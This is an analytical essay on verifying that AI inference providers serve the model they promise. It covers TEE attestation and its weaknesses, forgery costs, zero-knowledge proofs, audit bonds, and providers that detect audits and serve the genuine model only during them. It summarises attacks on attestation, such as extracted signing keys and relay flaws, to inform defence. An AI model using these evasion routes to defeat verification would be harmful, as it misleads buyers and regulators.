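Tests of outputs and measurements of power infer what software is running from its effects. Attestation is more direct, because the chip signs a record of the software loaded on it and the buyer checks the signature. Since a model rounded to 8 bits is a different file from the original, attestation could catch the rounding, which buyers can hardly detect from 100 replies. But the buyer has to trust the chip, its maker and everyone who can physically reach the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, avoid that trust but require much more computation.

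### How a buyer checks a machine

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the machine's operator. Cloud companies call this confidential computing. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the main steps of a check:

1. At the factory, the maker fuses a unique secret key into the chip. The maker also certifies the chip's signing key, so that anyone can recognise its signatures.
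2. As the machine starts, it measures each piece of software by computing a hash, which changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. It then updates a running record: new record = hash(old record, new measurement). Software that loads later can add to this record but can't erase anything from it.
3. The buyer sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip signs a reply that contains the record, the random number and the version of its own firmware. Because the number is new, the provider can't reuse last month's reply.
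5. The buyer checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the maker's root key.
6. The buyer compares the record with the value expected for a published build of the software. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical file with an identical hash.

A server that runs language models has GPUs as well as an ordinary processor, so the buyer needs evidence from both. If all the evidence matches the expected values, the buyer sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

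The last step, checking the attestation against known values, is often the hardest in practice. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), an earlier generation of security chips reached millions of computers, but nobody built a system to distribute the correct values. The blog also cites a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing and 84% named checking attestations as the top challenge.

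### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that someone holding a key certified by the chip's maker signed the record after receiving the buyer's challenge, and that the record matches the published build. If the key has never left its chip, the buyer can conclude that the chip started with that build.

An attestation record identifies the model only if the software also measures the weights, and does so at the right moment. If it hashes a 16-bit model and then rounds the weights to 4 bits, the buyer sees the correct hash but gets degraded service. Leaving important settings out of the measurement can cause the same problem. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this danger in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. The record also describes the machine only at launch, so an attacker who takes over the software later can change what it does without changing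 the record.

Even a complete record doesn't show that the model is any good. If OpenAI published a hash for GPT-6 Astra, buyers could use it to catch a reseller serving something else, but not to find out whether OpenAI had rounded the model's weights before computing the hash.

A matching build also does not mean that the software is safe. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that in November an attacker ran malicious code on the protected machines of NEAR AI, a provider that offers attestation. The attacker used flaws in the software, while the hardware worked as intended. The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's builds and noticed a missing password in August, but it missed the other flaws the attacker used. One good review protects every customer, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Miller knows of only one professional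 audit of the software behind these services, and of no provider with a bug bounty that covers it.

The signed reply also does not show where the machine is. Flashbots, a company that runs cryptocurrency services on such hardware, points out in *Mind the Gap* that the reply looks the same whether the machine is in a large data centre or a garage.

Attestation also covers only the environment that produced it. The operator can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run a different model there. This matters much more to a regulator than to a buyer whose prompts go to the first machine. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of their capacity. In about 116 days, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty.

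Hardware attestation also depends on the honesty of Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Anyone who controls a maker's certifying key could produce valid attestations for any software without owning a chip. A company buying tokens may accept that risk, but a government checking a rival's data centres probably won't if the maker has its headquarters in the rival's country.

### When silence counts against a provider

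If providers can't fake an attestation, they can hide poor service only by not offering one. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers should then treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality, and that sellers will disclose in order of quality, starting with the best.

Suppose five providers offer service worth $3.00, $2.50, $2.00, $1.50 and $1.00 per million tokens, and attestation is free. If nobody attests, buyers pay the average, $2.00. The best provider attests because it can then charge $3.00. Service from the other four is worth $1.75 on average, so the $2.50 provider attests too. The average for the remaining providers falls to $1.50, so the $2.00 provider attests, and then to $1.25, so the $1.50 provider does the same. Only the worst provider has not attested, and buyers can infer that its service is worth $1.00.

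With two levels of quality, this takes a single step. In the 40% market, faithful providers attest and charge up to $3.00. Buyers conclude that the silent providers are degraded and stop buying from them. The market gains the same 40 cents of surplus as it would from a perfect test, without a regulator making attestation compulsory. Attestation also works when providers choose their quality, because a provider that switches to a rounded model can no longer attest to running the original.

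The argument weakens when attestation is expensive. A faithful provider can bear an attestation cost of up to $1.00 per million tokens. In the 60% market, it already earns up to 20 cents without attesting, so it would be the first to attest only if the cost were below 80 cents. Between 80 cents and $1.00, there are two stable outcomes. In one, nobody attests, because buyers don't penalise silence and no provider wants to go first. In the other, all faithful providers attest, because buyers would take a silent provider for a degraded one.

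Providers may also attest even when doing so lowers total surplus. If attestation costs 40 cents, a faithful provider in the 60% market raises its profit from 20 cents to 60 by attesting. Once all the faithful providers attest, average surplus falls from 52 cents to 36, because the degraded providers lose more than the faithful ones gain. Attestation raises total surplus in this market only if it costs less than about 13 cents. This calculation assumes that quality is fixed. If unchecked providers would all degrade their service, there would be no trade without attestation, and it would be worth having at any cost up to $1.00.

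Honest providers may also be unable to attest. Nvidia shipped the H100 with a confidential mode in 2023, but a host with older chips may have nothing comparable, and a reseller depends on its supplier for evidence. Ronald Dye analysed a similar problem in 1985. Investors who don't know whether a company's managers have any information can't be sure that silence means bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have no information.

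If attestation is free in the 60% market but only 10 of the 60 faithful providers have the hardware for it, 50 faithful providers and 40 degraded ones remain unattested. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay up to $2.11 for service from any of them. The degraded providers can then earn up to 91 cents per million tokens, almost as much as before.

If 30 of the 60 faithful providers have the hardware, the group that does not attest contains 30 faithful providers and 40 degraded ones, so it is 43% faithful. That is below the 50% threshold, so buyers stop buying from the group, and 30 faithful providers lose their business because their chips do not support attestation. Average surplus falls from 52 cents to 30. The harm begins when more than 20 of the 60 can attest, and it ends only as the others replace their hardware. Attestation can therefore make a market worse while it is spreading,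 even if it eventually improves the market.

Disclosure also depends on buyers knowing which sellers haven't disclosed. A customer comparing ten token services can see which ones don't attest, but a regulator can't conclude anything from the lack of attestation at a data centre it has never heard of. Lucid Computing concedes that the monitoring system it plans to test can't verify what happens on undeclared machines.

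### What attestation costs and who uses it

The main drawback of running GPUs in confidential mode is slower service, because the mode encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs. The arithmetic inside each GPU is almost unaffected.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Nvidia B200s by switching the mode on and off and keeping everything else the same. Both work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in the results, but they report the bad ones as well as the good. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% with standard software or unfavourable workloads. Training on eight chips slowed by 10% to 13%.

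Much of that range comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Sending one took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 separate instructions took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. Bundling the instructions in advance reduced that ratio to 1.04. A provider can avoid most of the slowdown if it has engineers who know how to do this.

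In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found a performance loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank as the chips processed more text at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), researchers at Mozilla, found a larger gap on an H100 rented from Google in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The ordinary service produced 17.7% more tokens than the confidential one with a small model, and 21.1% more with a larger one. Users of the confidential service also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. The larger model reached its maximum output with fewer simultaneous users, so a provider that tested only at quiet times might buy too few chips. The researchers suggest planning for 15% to 25% extra capacity.

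The table applies these results to the running example, on the assumption that the whole $2.00 cost of faithful service rises as each machine produces fewer tokens.

| Test | Fewer tokens produced | Added cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured B200s | 1% to 3% | 2 to 6 cents |
| Chrapek and Copik, H100 | 4% to 8% | 8 to 17 cents |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% | 35 and 42 cents |
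| Asad and Grunseid, B200s with high penalties | 30% to 40% | 86 cents to $1.33 |

Only the worst of these would use up a faithful provider's $1.00 margin. But the Mozilla figures are well above the 13 cents at which attestation stops adding to surplus in the 60% market with fixed quality, so configuration matters even for providers whose margins would cover the cost of doing it carelessly.

Some providers have already accepted the cost for another reason, to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their data. Apple, Google and Meta all run systems of this kind, according to the LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that Cohere added such protection in September and plans to publish its model-serving software so that outside auditors can check it. OpenAI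 began testing a similar feature with a small group of customers on 25 November and has not announced a price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026).

Proving privacy takes much of the same evidence as proving faithful service, because a customer can't know that software keeps prompts secret without knowing which software is running. A provider that already sells privacy may need to do little more than measure the weights and publish the result to prove which model it serves.

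Attested services are still a tiny part of the token market. Miller puts their share at no more than 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day. The share has probably shrunk since, because OpenRouter disconnected one of these services, Phala, which had received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from it until 11 November. OpenRouter did so after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and someone used them. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Because so few providers attest, a buyer can't infer much from the fact that a provider doesn't.

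### The price of a forgery

Providers can forge attestation evidence at a cost, although disclosure theory assumes that nobody can. Attestation therefore deters a dishonest provider only if forging the evidence costs more than the provider would profit from it.

A degraded provider that passes as faithful earns $1.80 per million tokens. If forging requires a one-off payment of *K* dollars, the provider recovers it after selling *K*/1.80 million tokens. A provider that could earn $1.00 per million tokens from faithful service gains only $0.80 more by cheating, so it must sell *K*/0.80 million tokens to recover the payment.

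According to Unmitigated Risk, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors in October 2025 with a device that cost about $1,000. Someone with such a key can produce valid attestations for software running outside any protected environment. A provider selling degraded service would recover the cost of the device after about 556 million tokens, or after 1.25 billion if it gave up an honest business to do so.

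These are small quantities. At 40 billion tokens a day, the low end of Phala's former traffic, 556 million tokens take 20 minutes. Buyers might limit the damage by accepting no more output under one key than one machine could produce. But an H100 in the Mozilla test produced about 1,240 tokens a second in confidential mode, and at that rate the forger would still break even in just over five days.

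The $1,000 covers equipment but not skilled labour, the risk of prosecution or the business a provider would lose if customers found out. The speed of discovery matters as much as the price of the device, because a provider selling 40 billion tokens a day makes $72,000 for each day that a forgery lasts. *K* would therefore have to be at least $72,000 even if the maker revoked the stolen key within a day.

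Chip makers don't promise to stop attacks by people with physical access to the machine. AMD cited this limit when it announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for one such attack. The same attestation is therefore stronger evidence from a provider that rents a server in someone else's guarded data centre than from one that owns the building, because the renter would have to break in or bribe somebody to reach the machine.

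Flashbots describes two ways to tell these cases apart. Its own protocol ties the chip's evidence to a second key certified by the data centre's owner. Intel has proposed a simpler scheme in which a cloud company signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to its fleet. Either would raise *K* for a tenant, because a machine in a garage would have no endorsement from Google or Amazon, but they wouldn't help much against a provider that endorses its own machines.

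Some attacks on these chips expose data without making forgery possible. Unmitigated Risk also cites 2026 research in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from protected machines. That is a serious failure for a customer buying privacy, but it doesn't let the provider pass off one model as another.

A buyer can also check a genuine machine and then unknowingly send prompts to a different one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The affected products included Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp.

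*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, the researchers' own account (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 for the original flaw and scores of 9.1 or more for some related ones. It gives no cost for the attack, which doesn't need physical access but does assume that a temporary key has leaked from the protected machine. A provider that could obtain this key could show every buyer evidence from one genuine machine and answer their requests from many cheaper ones, so *K* might be little more than the price of the genuine machine. This problem looks easier to fix than the physical one. The researchers recommend attesting after the connection is established, and one affected company, Privasys, switched to this method in September.

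### Attaching a test result to a model

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how good it is. An auditor can test the model and publish the score alongside the hash, but the model's owner won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't hand over the questions in case the owner trains the model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the weights and the questions in a protected environment that neither side can look into.

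The environment creates an encryption key and attests to both the key and the software it is running. The owner encrypts the weights with that key before sending them, and the auditor does the same with the test. The software runs the test and publishes a single score, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test. When customers later use the service, the software loads only a model with the same hash, and each reply includes evidence linking it to the audited score.

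The prototype ran an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's protected machines, which had no GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $58 per million tokens instead of $1.20. No provider in the running example could serve customers at that cost. The audit is more affordable because the provider pays for it only once per version. A test using a million tokens would add about 6 cents per million if the provider spread its cost over a billion tokens of sales.

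To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues rounded the model to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51.4% on general knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the unrounded model on a GPU, although other settings differed too. Their protocol can prove that a rounded copy came from a particular original, so an owner could have the copy audited and serve the original, but customers would then have a certified score for a somewhat different model. Protected GPUs should remove most of the need for this. The researchers expected these GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times the cost of ordinary GPU service, and later measurements on B200s suggest it could be far lower.

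They also propose running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each customer can choose which maker to trust. A forger would then have to break the security of chips from the maker that the customer chose. But the owner's weights would be on every type of chip, so a break in any one of them could expose the model.

A regulator could use the same method to confirm that a tenant's model had passed a safety evaluation without exposing the tenant's code or data. Licensors could use attestation to prevent unauthorised deployments. Gloria Z describes designs in which the model's owner encrypts the weights and releases the key only after checking the machine's attestation, so a thief who took the encrypted file couldn't run the model. This doesn't help once an unencrypted copy has leaked, because anyone who has it can run it on any machine.

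### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider can use one to prove that a language model's reply came from a particular set of weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a code that fixes them without revealing them. After running the model, it computes a proof that the committed weights produce this reply from the buyer's prompt. The buyer can check the proof on any computer, without access to the weights.

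Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes *n*³ steps. The buyer can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

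*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This check takes about 3*n*² steps, and a wrong *C* is very unlikely to pass if the buyer picks *r* from a large enough range. With *n* = 4,096, it takes about 1,400 times fewer steps than recomputing the product. The buyer sees the matrices, so the check alone isn't a zero-knowledge proof. Zero-knowledge proof systems keep the weights secret by using related random checks on committed numbers.

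The provider does the expensive part, because it has to turn the model's whole calculation into a form it can prove. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at "several orders of magnitude", and Schnabl and colleagues also describe it as orders of magnitude. If proving a reply costs 1,000 times as much as producing it, proving a million tokens costs $2,000 in the running example. A faithful provider has $1.00 to spend on the proof, so the proof would have to cost no more than half as much as producing the tokens.

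In return, the buyer no longer has to worry about stolen chip keys, the maker's honesty or the location of the machine. The proof also covers the particular reply, while attestation covers the software present at launch. The proof still doesn't show that the model is good, that the provider had permission to run it or that no other model is running alongside it. It also doesn't keep the prompt secret from the provider. Computing on encrypted data would keep it secret without a trusted chip, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes such methods as still impractical for large language models.

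For open-weight models, a buyer can get much of the assurance of a zero-knowledge proof with less computation by recomputing replies from recorded traces, as TOPLOC does. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for closed models.

A provider could make proofs affordable by proving only a small sample of its replies. It would first commit to all of them, and the buyer would then choose which ones it had to prove. If a proof costs 1,000 times as much as the service, a budget of $1.00 per million tokens pays for proofs of one token in 2,000. A provider that degraded every reply would fail the first check. One that degraded a tenth of them would pass that check 90% of the time, so whether cheating was worth the risk would depend on what the provider stood to lose if caught.

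## Audits, penalties and bonds

A buyer who can check, or audit, only a few deals can still deter a provider from degrading service on any of them, as long as the provider can't predict which deals the buyer will audit and loses enough when it fails. The loss can come out of a bond, which is money the provider deposits before the contract starts and forfeits if an audit finds degraded service.

### Why a few checks can be enough

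Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm whose income outsiders can learn only through a costly check. If nobody checks, the firm will always report whichever income lets it pay least. The best contract with fixed rules therefore resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a set sum when it does well and is checked only when it reports doing badly.

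Townsend then showed that checking only some of the bad reports, chosen at random, can be better still. Suppose a project returns $100 or $40, and its owner agrees to pay an investor $60 after a good result and $30 after a bad one. An owner who admits to a good result keeps $40. An owner who lies keeps $70 if the investor doesn't check, but loses the whole $100 if the investor does. If the investor checks at least three in seven bad reports, the owner gains nothing on average by lying, so checking every bad report would waste money.

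Harsher penalties allow fewer checks. In Townsend's model, the chance of a check can fall almost to zero if the penalty can grow without limit. But real penalties have limits, and the owner in this example has only $100 to lose. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) assumes that nobody can pay more than they own. It finds that random audits are still generally best, and that people who pass one should get a rebate. Later economists reached similar conclusions in very general models of taxation and insurance.

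The number of checks a buyer needs doesn't grow with the size of the service. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed auditing system for language models, gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches only 1% of the bad replies but never raises a false alarm. Checking about 3,000 random requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider, whether it handles a million requests a day or a billion. The absence of false alarms is crucial because those checks would flag only about three bad replies, and a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag as many replies from an honest provider.

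### The size of the bond

Let *G* be the provider's gain from degrading a contract, *a* the chance of an audit, *d* the audit's detection rate, *f* its false alarm rate and *B* the bond. A provider that degrades its service gains *G* but loses an average of *adB* in forfeited bonds. A faithful provider loses an average of *afB* to false alarms. Faithful service is therefore at least as profitable if

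*a*(*d* − *f*)*B* ≥ *G*.

Take a contract for 1,000 million tokens in the running example. Degrading the service saves the provider 80 cents per million, or $800. If the buyer audits 10% of contracts, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the bond must be at least

$800 / (0.10 × 0.85) ≈ $9,400.

That is about three times the $3,000 that the whole contract is worth to the buyer. A faithful provider expects to lose about $47 to false alarms, which it can cover from a margin of up to $1,000.

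| Audit policy | Smallest bond | Faithful provider's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of contracts, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | $9,412 | $47 |
| The same test on every contract | $941 | $47 |
| 10% of contracts, bond lost only after two failed tests | $9,907 | $2.50 |
| 10% of contracts, 10% detection, 5% false alarms | $160,000 | $800 |

Auditing every contract cuts the bond to a tenth, but a faithful provider still expects to lose $47 because it forfeits the smaller bond ten times as often. Its expected loss is *fG*/(*d* − *f*), which depends on the test's accuracy but not on how often the buyer uses it. Requiring a second failed test before taking the bond greatly reduces this loss if the two tests make independent errors.

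The last row roughly matches the case of a buyer who tries to detect an 8-bit copy from 100 replies. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) derives a similar condition for cryptographic proofs that cover only a sample of a model's calculation. In its example, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding a single faulty part. The penalty must then be more than 53.7 times the gain if the auditor checks every job, and more than 537 times if it checks a tenth of them. For the $800 gain, checking a tenth of the jobs would require a bond of about $430,000.

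### Who can afford it

A provider that posts a bond loses the use of the money. Suppose the contract lasts a year and the bond earns no interest. Tying up $9,400 costs a large provider that borrows at 6% about $565, and a small one that borrows at 12% about $1,130. That is more than the $1,000 the small provider could earn, so it can't profitably take the contract even if it is honest and efficient.

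More frequent audits allow smaller bonds, which lets small providers take part. A provider that can post only $2,000 is deterred from cheating if the buyer audits 47% of its contracts. Tests of a model's replies cost about a dollar or less, so the buyer might as well check every contract. More thorough audits are expensive enough that the buyer has to weigh more audits against a larger bond. If an audit costs $1,000, the combined cost of audits and capital for the small provider is lowest when the buyer audits about 34% of contracts and asks for a $2,800 bond. That combined cost is about $670 per contract, which leaves an honest provider with a profit of up to $280.

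The buyer could instead hold back part of the price. If it tests every contract, it could pay $1,106 whatever the result and another $941 if the provider passes. A faithful provider would pass 95% of the time and just cover its $2,000 cost, while a degraded one would pass 10% of the time and just cover its $1,200 cost. But the buyer could then save $941 by falsely reporting a failure. A buyer who collects forfeited bonds would also gain from a false report, so a neutral party should hold the money and run the test.

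Large providers may want one bond to cover many customers. With a shared bond, a provider with 100 of these contracts could gain $80,000 by degrading service on all of them and lose only $9,400, unless the first failed audit allowed every customer to stop paying.

### Auditors who expect to find nothing

If the bond works, every provider is faithful and audits produce only false alarms. As Border and Sobel point out, someone who has induced honesty already knows what an audit will reveal. That is a reason not to carry it out, and a rebate owed to those who pass would be another. But once providers realise that nobody is auditing them, they will start to degrade their service.

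Without a firm commitment to audit, the market may settle at a low level of cheating. Suppose an audit costs $100, the auditor keeps forfeited bonds, and the test detects 90% of degraded service with no false alarms. The bond is then $8,889, and auditing a degraded contract brings in $8,000 on average. The auditor breaks even if one contract in 80 is degraded and loses money if fewer are. With a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor would instead want to audit everyone, because each audit of a faithful provider would bring in about $470 on average.

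*Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows how a government that can't commit to an income tax audit policy can do as well as one that can. It puts a manager in charge of audits and bases the manager's pay on publicly observable totals. Compute buyers might similarly pay an auditor for each check it completes on contracts drawn by public lottery. Paying for each violation found would work badly, because a successful audit programme finds hardly any. Di Porto used Italian audit data to estimate what tax enforcement loses when auditors act on their own incentives instead of following a policy fixed in advance.

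### Providers that recognise an audit

A provider could degrade its service and still pass audits by using the real model whenever it recognises one. If it recognises a share *w* of audits, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates shrinks from *d* − *f* to (1 − *w*)(*d* − *f*). Recognising half of them doubles the necessary bond to about $18,800, and recognising 90% raises it to $94,000.

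*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for running language models on networks of independent machines, has two defences against owners who run the right model only when audited. Owners can't tell checks from live requests. They also have to commit to a record of their machines' calculations before a random draw decides which parts they must reveal, so they learn what the auditor will examine too late to go back and run the right model.

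A commercial provider could do much the same by publishing a hash of each day's records and afterwards letting an auditor choose which records to check. The auditor would need to see some customers' prompts, so either the customers would have to agree or the check would have to run inside a protected environment.

### Auditors paid by the firms they check

An auditor that a provider chooses and pays has a reason to pass it. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under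 the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

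Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit usually cost more than that, so auditors had probably not taken some of the readings. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, and that 73% were only just within it. When engineers checked, 59% of the particulate readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

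The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each part needs the others. For example, repeating some readings does little good if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. The regulator was also willing to act on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. Compute audits that no regulator enforces would need a bond or some other penalty to have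 the same effect.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose similar safeguards for audits of leading AI developers. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to audit the auditors. They are more cautious about payment than the Gujarat researchers, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They also want findings to expire when a system changes, because a conclusion can become misleading within days.

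An independent auditor can do little if the provider controls the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor whose customers find it expensive to switch. These customers monitor less because they can do little with what they find, so the vendor meets the minimum paperwork standard and spends less on preventing harm. In an example with illustrative numbers, the chance of harm is 37% when customers are locked in and 27% when switching is easier. It falls to zero when an independent auditor can also gather evidence without the vendor's help. The same mechanism fits customers who reserve clusters for years.

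### What compute auditors can do

An auditor can repeat a sample of the provider's jobs and compare the results. If they differ, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating a whole job. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a procedure in which the provider and auditor first compare their results halfway through the job. If these match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single step where they agree on the starting point but not on the result, and the referee runs that step. A job with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

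This works only if honest machines get the same answer, but different chips often round differently. *Verde* (2025), which covers training as well as inference, controls the order of arithmetic operations so that a rerun gives exactly the same bits. *TAO* (2025) instead lets chips run normally and allows a margin of error for each type of operation. If the theoretical margin is too loose to settle a dispute, a committee votes, guided by the errors that honest machines normally make. The loser pays a penalty. A provider might still make small savings that keep its errors within the margin.

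*Game of Coding* (2026) points out that systems which accept a result unless somebody objects often allow several days for objections. The provider's bond has to stay locked during that time, which makes the bond more expensive. Such systems also need at least one honest party to keep rerunning jobs, even when it expects to find nothing wrong.

A rerun shows whether a declared job gave the declared result, but not what else the hardware did. Logs and site visits can help establish the rest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates audits of how much computing power a cloud company provides to its customers as moderately effective. It rates site visits highly, although they are expensive and can be staged. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working replicas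 with serial-number stickers in place of servers already smuggled to China. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines work, in addition to reading their labels.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If a tenth of an owner's chips had gone missing, 29 requests would have a 95% chance of including a missing one. The requests would show where the chips were, but not how the owner had used them.

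### Paying for results

Buyers can also tie payment to results instead of auditing the machine. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that simple versions of this fail when the buyer can leave at any time. In one of its examples, which uses benchmark results on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, and Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run.

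If the buyer pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider gets one payment whichever model it uses. Reaching that first success costs about 2.75 times as much with Opus, so the provider uses Sonnet. If the buyer instead offers a large sum for succeeding at every task, but leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid and again uses Sonnet.

The proposed solution is to keep a running score of how well the results fit the cheaper model. Each success multiplies the score by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. When the buyer leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum if the score is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. Two successes and one failure give a score of 0.86, so the provider is paid. Over a long contract, the provider has to succeed on about 56% of tasks to be paid, roughly halfway between the two models' success rates.

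Velasevic and colleagues prove that if the buyer may leave at any time, no other contract can deter the switch with a smaller maximum payment. But if the buyer might leave after one task, the payment has to be at least nine times the extra cost of running Opus, because using Opus raises the provider's chance of being paid by only 11 percentage points. This is the same calculation as for the bond, with a reward in place of a penalty.

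The rule is also harsh on honest providers, since one that runs Opus on a single task goes unpaid 39% of the time. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 20 would reduce this risk to at most 5%, no matter when the buyer leaves. But a single failure raises the score only to 1.28, so a provider hired for one task would be paid even if it failed. The higher cut-off works better when the buyer judges results in large batches, perhaps once a month.

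In a test on the same benchmark, a contract designed to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7 also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so some of the gaps between models may be due to luck. For buyers who don't know the models' success rates, Velasevic and colleagues also offer a version that uses only a promised level of quality and the observed results. Both versions require the buyer to have enough bargaining power to set the terms and to be able to judge each result, which buyers of credence goods often can't do.

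### What insurers add

A small provider that can't post the full bond might buy insurance for the rest. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that promise to pay for AI errors their staff miss. Insurance makes this promise a better guide to a firm's quality only if the insurer checks the firm. Otherwise good and bad firms pay the same premium, so the insured part of the promise doesn't help clients tell them apart.

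In the running example, suppose a provider posts $2,000 and an insurer covers the other $7,400. With 10% audits, the insurer expects to pay out $37 for a faithful provider and $666 for a degraded one. If 60% of providers are faithful and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone about $289 to break even, so faithful providers subsidise degraded ones. A provider that switches to degraded service adds $170 to its own expected losses but gains $800.

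In Bauer's formula, a promise can count for at most *W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*, where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *q* is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals the firm's quality, and *λ* is the insurer's mark-up. Without a mark-up, the $9,400 in the example counts as $2,000 if the insurer never audits, $5,700 if its audits succeed half the time, and the full amount if they always succeed. An insurer of token providers would also have to keep auditing, because a provider can change its model after the insurer has set the premium.

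According to Bauer, insurers began to offer AI liability cover with limits in the tens of millions during 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. If Bauer is right, higher limits alone won't help buyers tell good providers from bad.

An insurer that inspects thoroughly could eventually make the promise unnecessary, because buyers learn some of what it finds from policy terms disclosed in tenders and ratings published by brokers, and can then judge the provider directly.

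## Reputation, ratings and standard grades

A provider that posts no bond still risks losing the profit it expects from repeat customers if it cheats. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out in a 1981 paper when that risk is enough to keep a seller honest. The price has to be higher than the seller's cost, because a seller that makes no profit on honest sales loses nothing when its customers leave.

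### When repeat custom is enough

Let *m* be a provider's margin on faithful service, *s* what it saves by degrading the service, and *T* the number of years before customers notice. The provider discounts future sales at a rate *ρ* per year, partly because of interest and partly because some customers would leave anyway, so a dollar of sales *T* years from now is worth *D* = 1/(1 + *ρ*)^*T* today.

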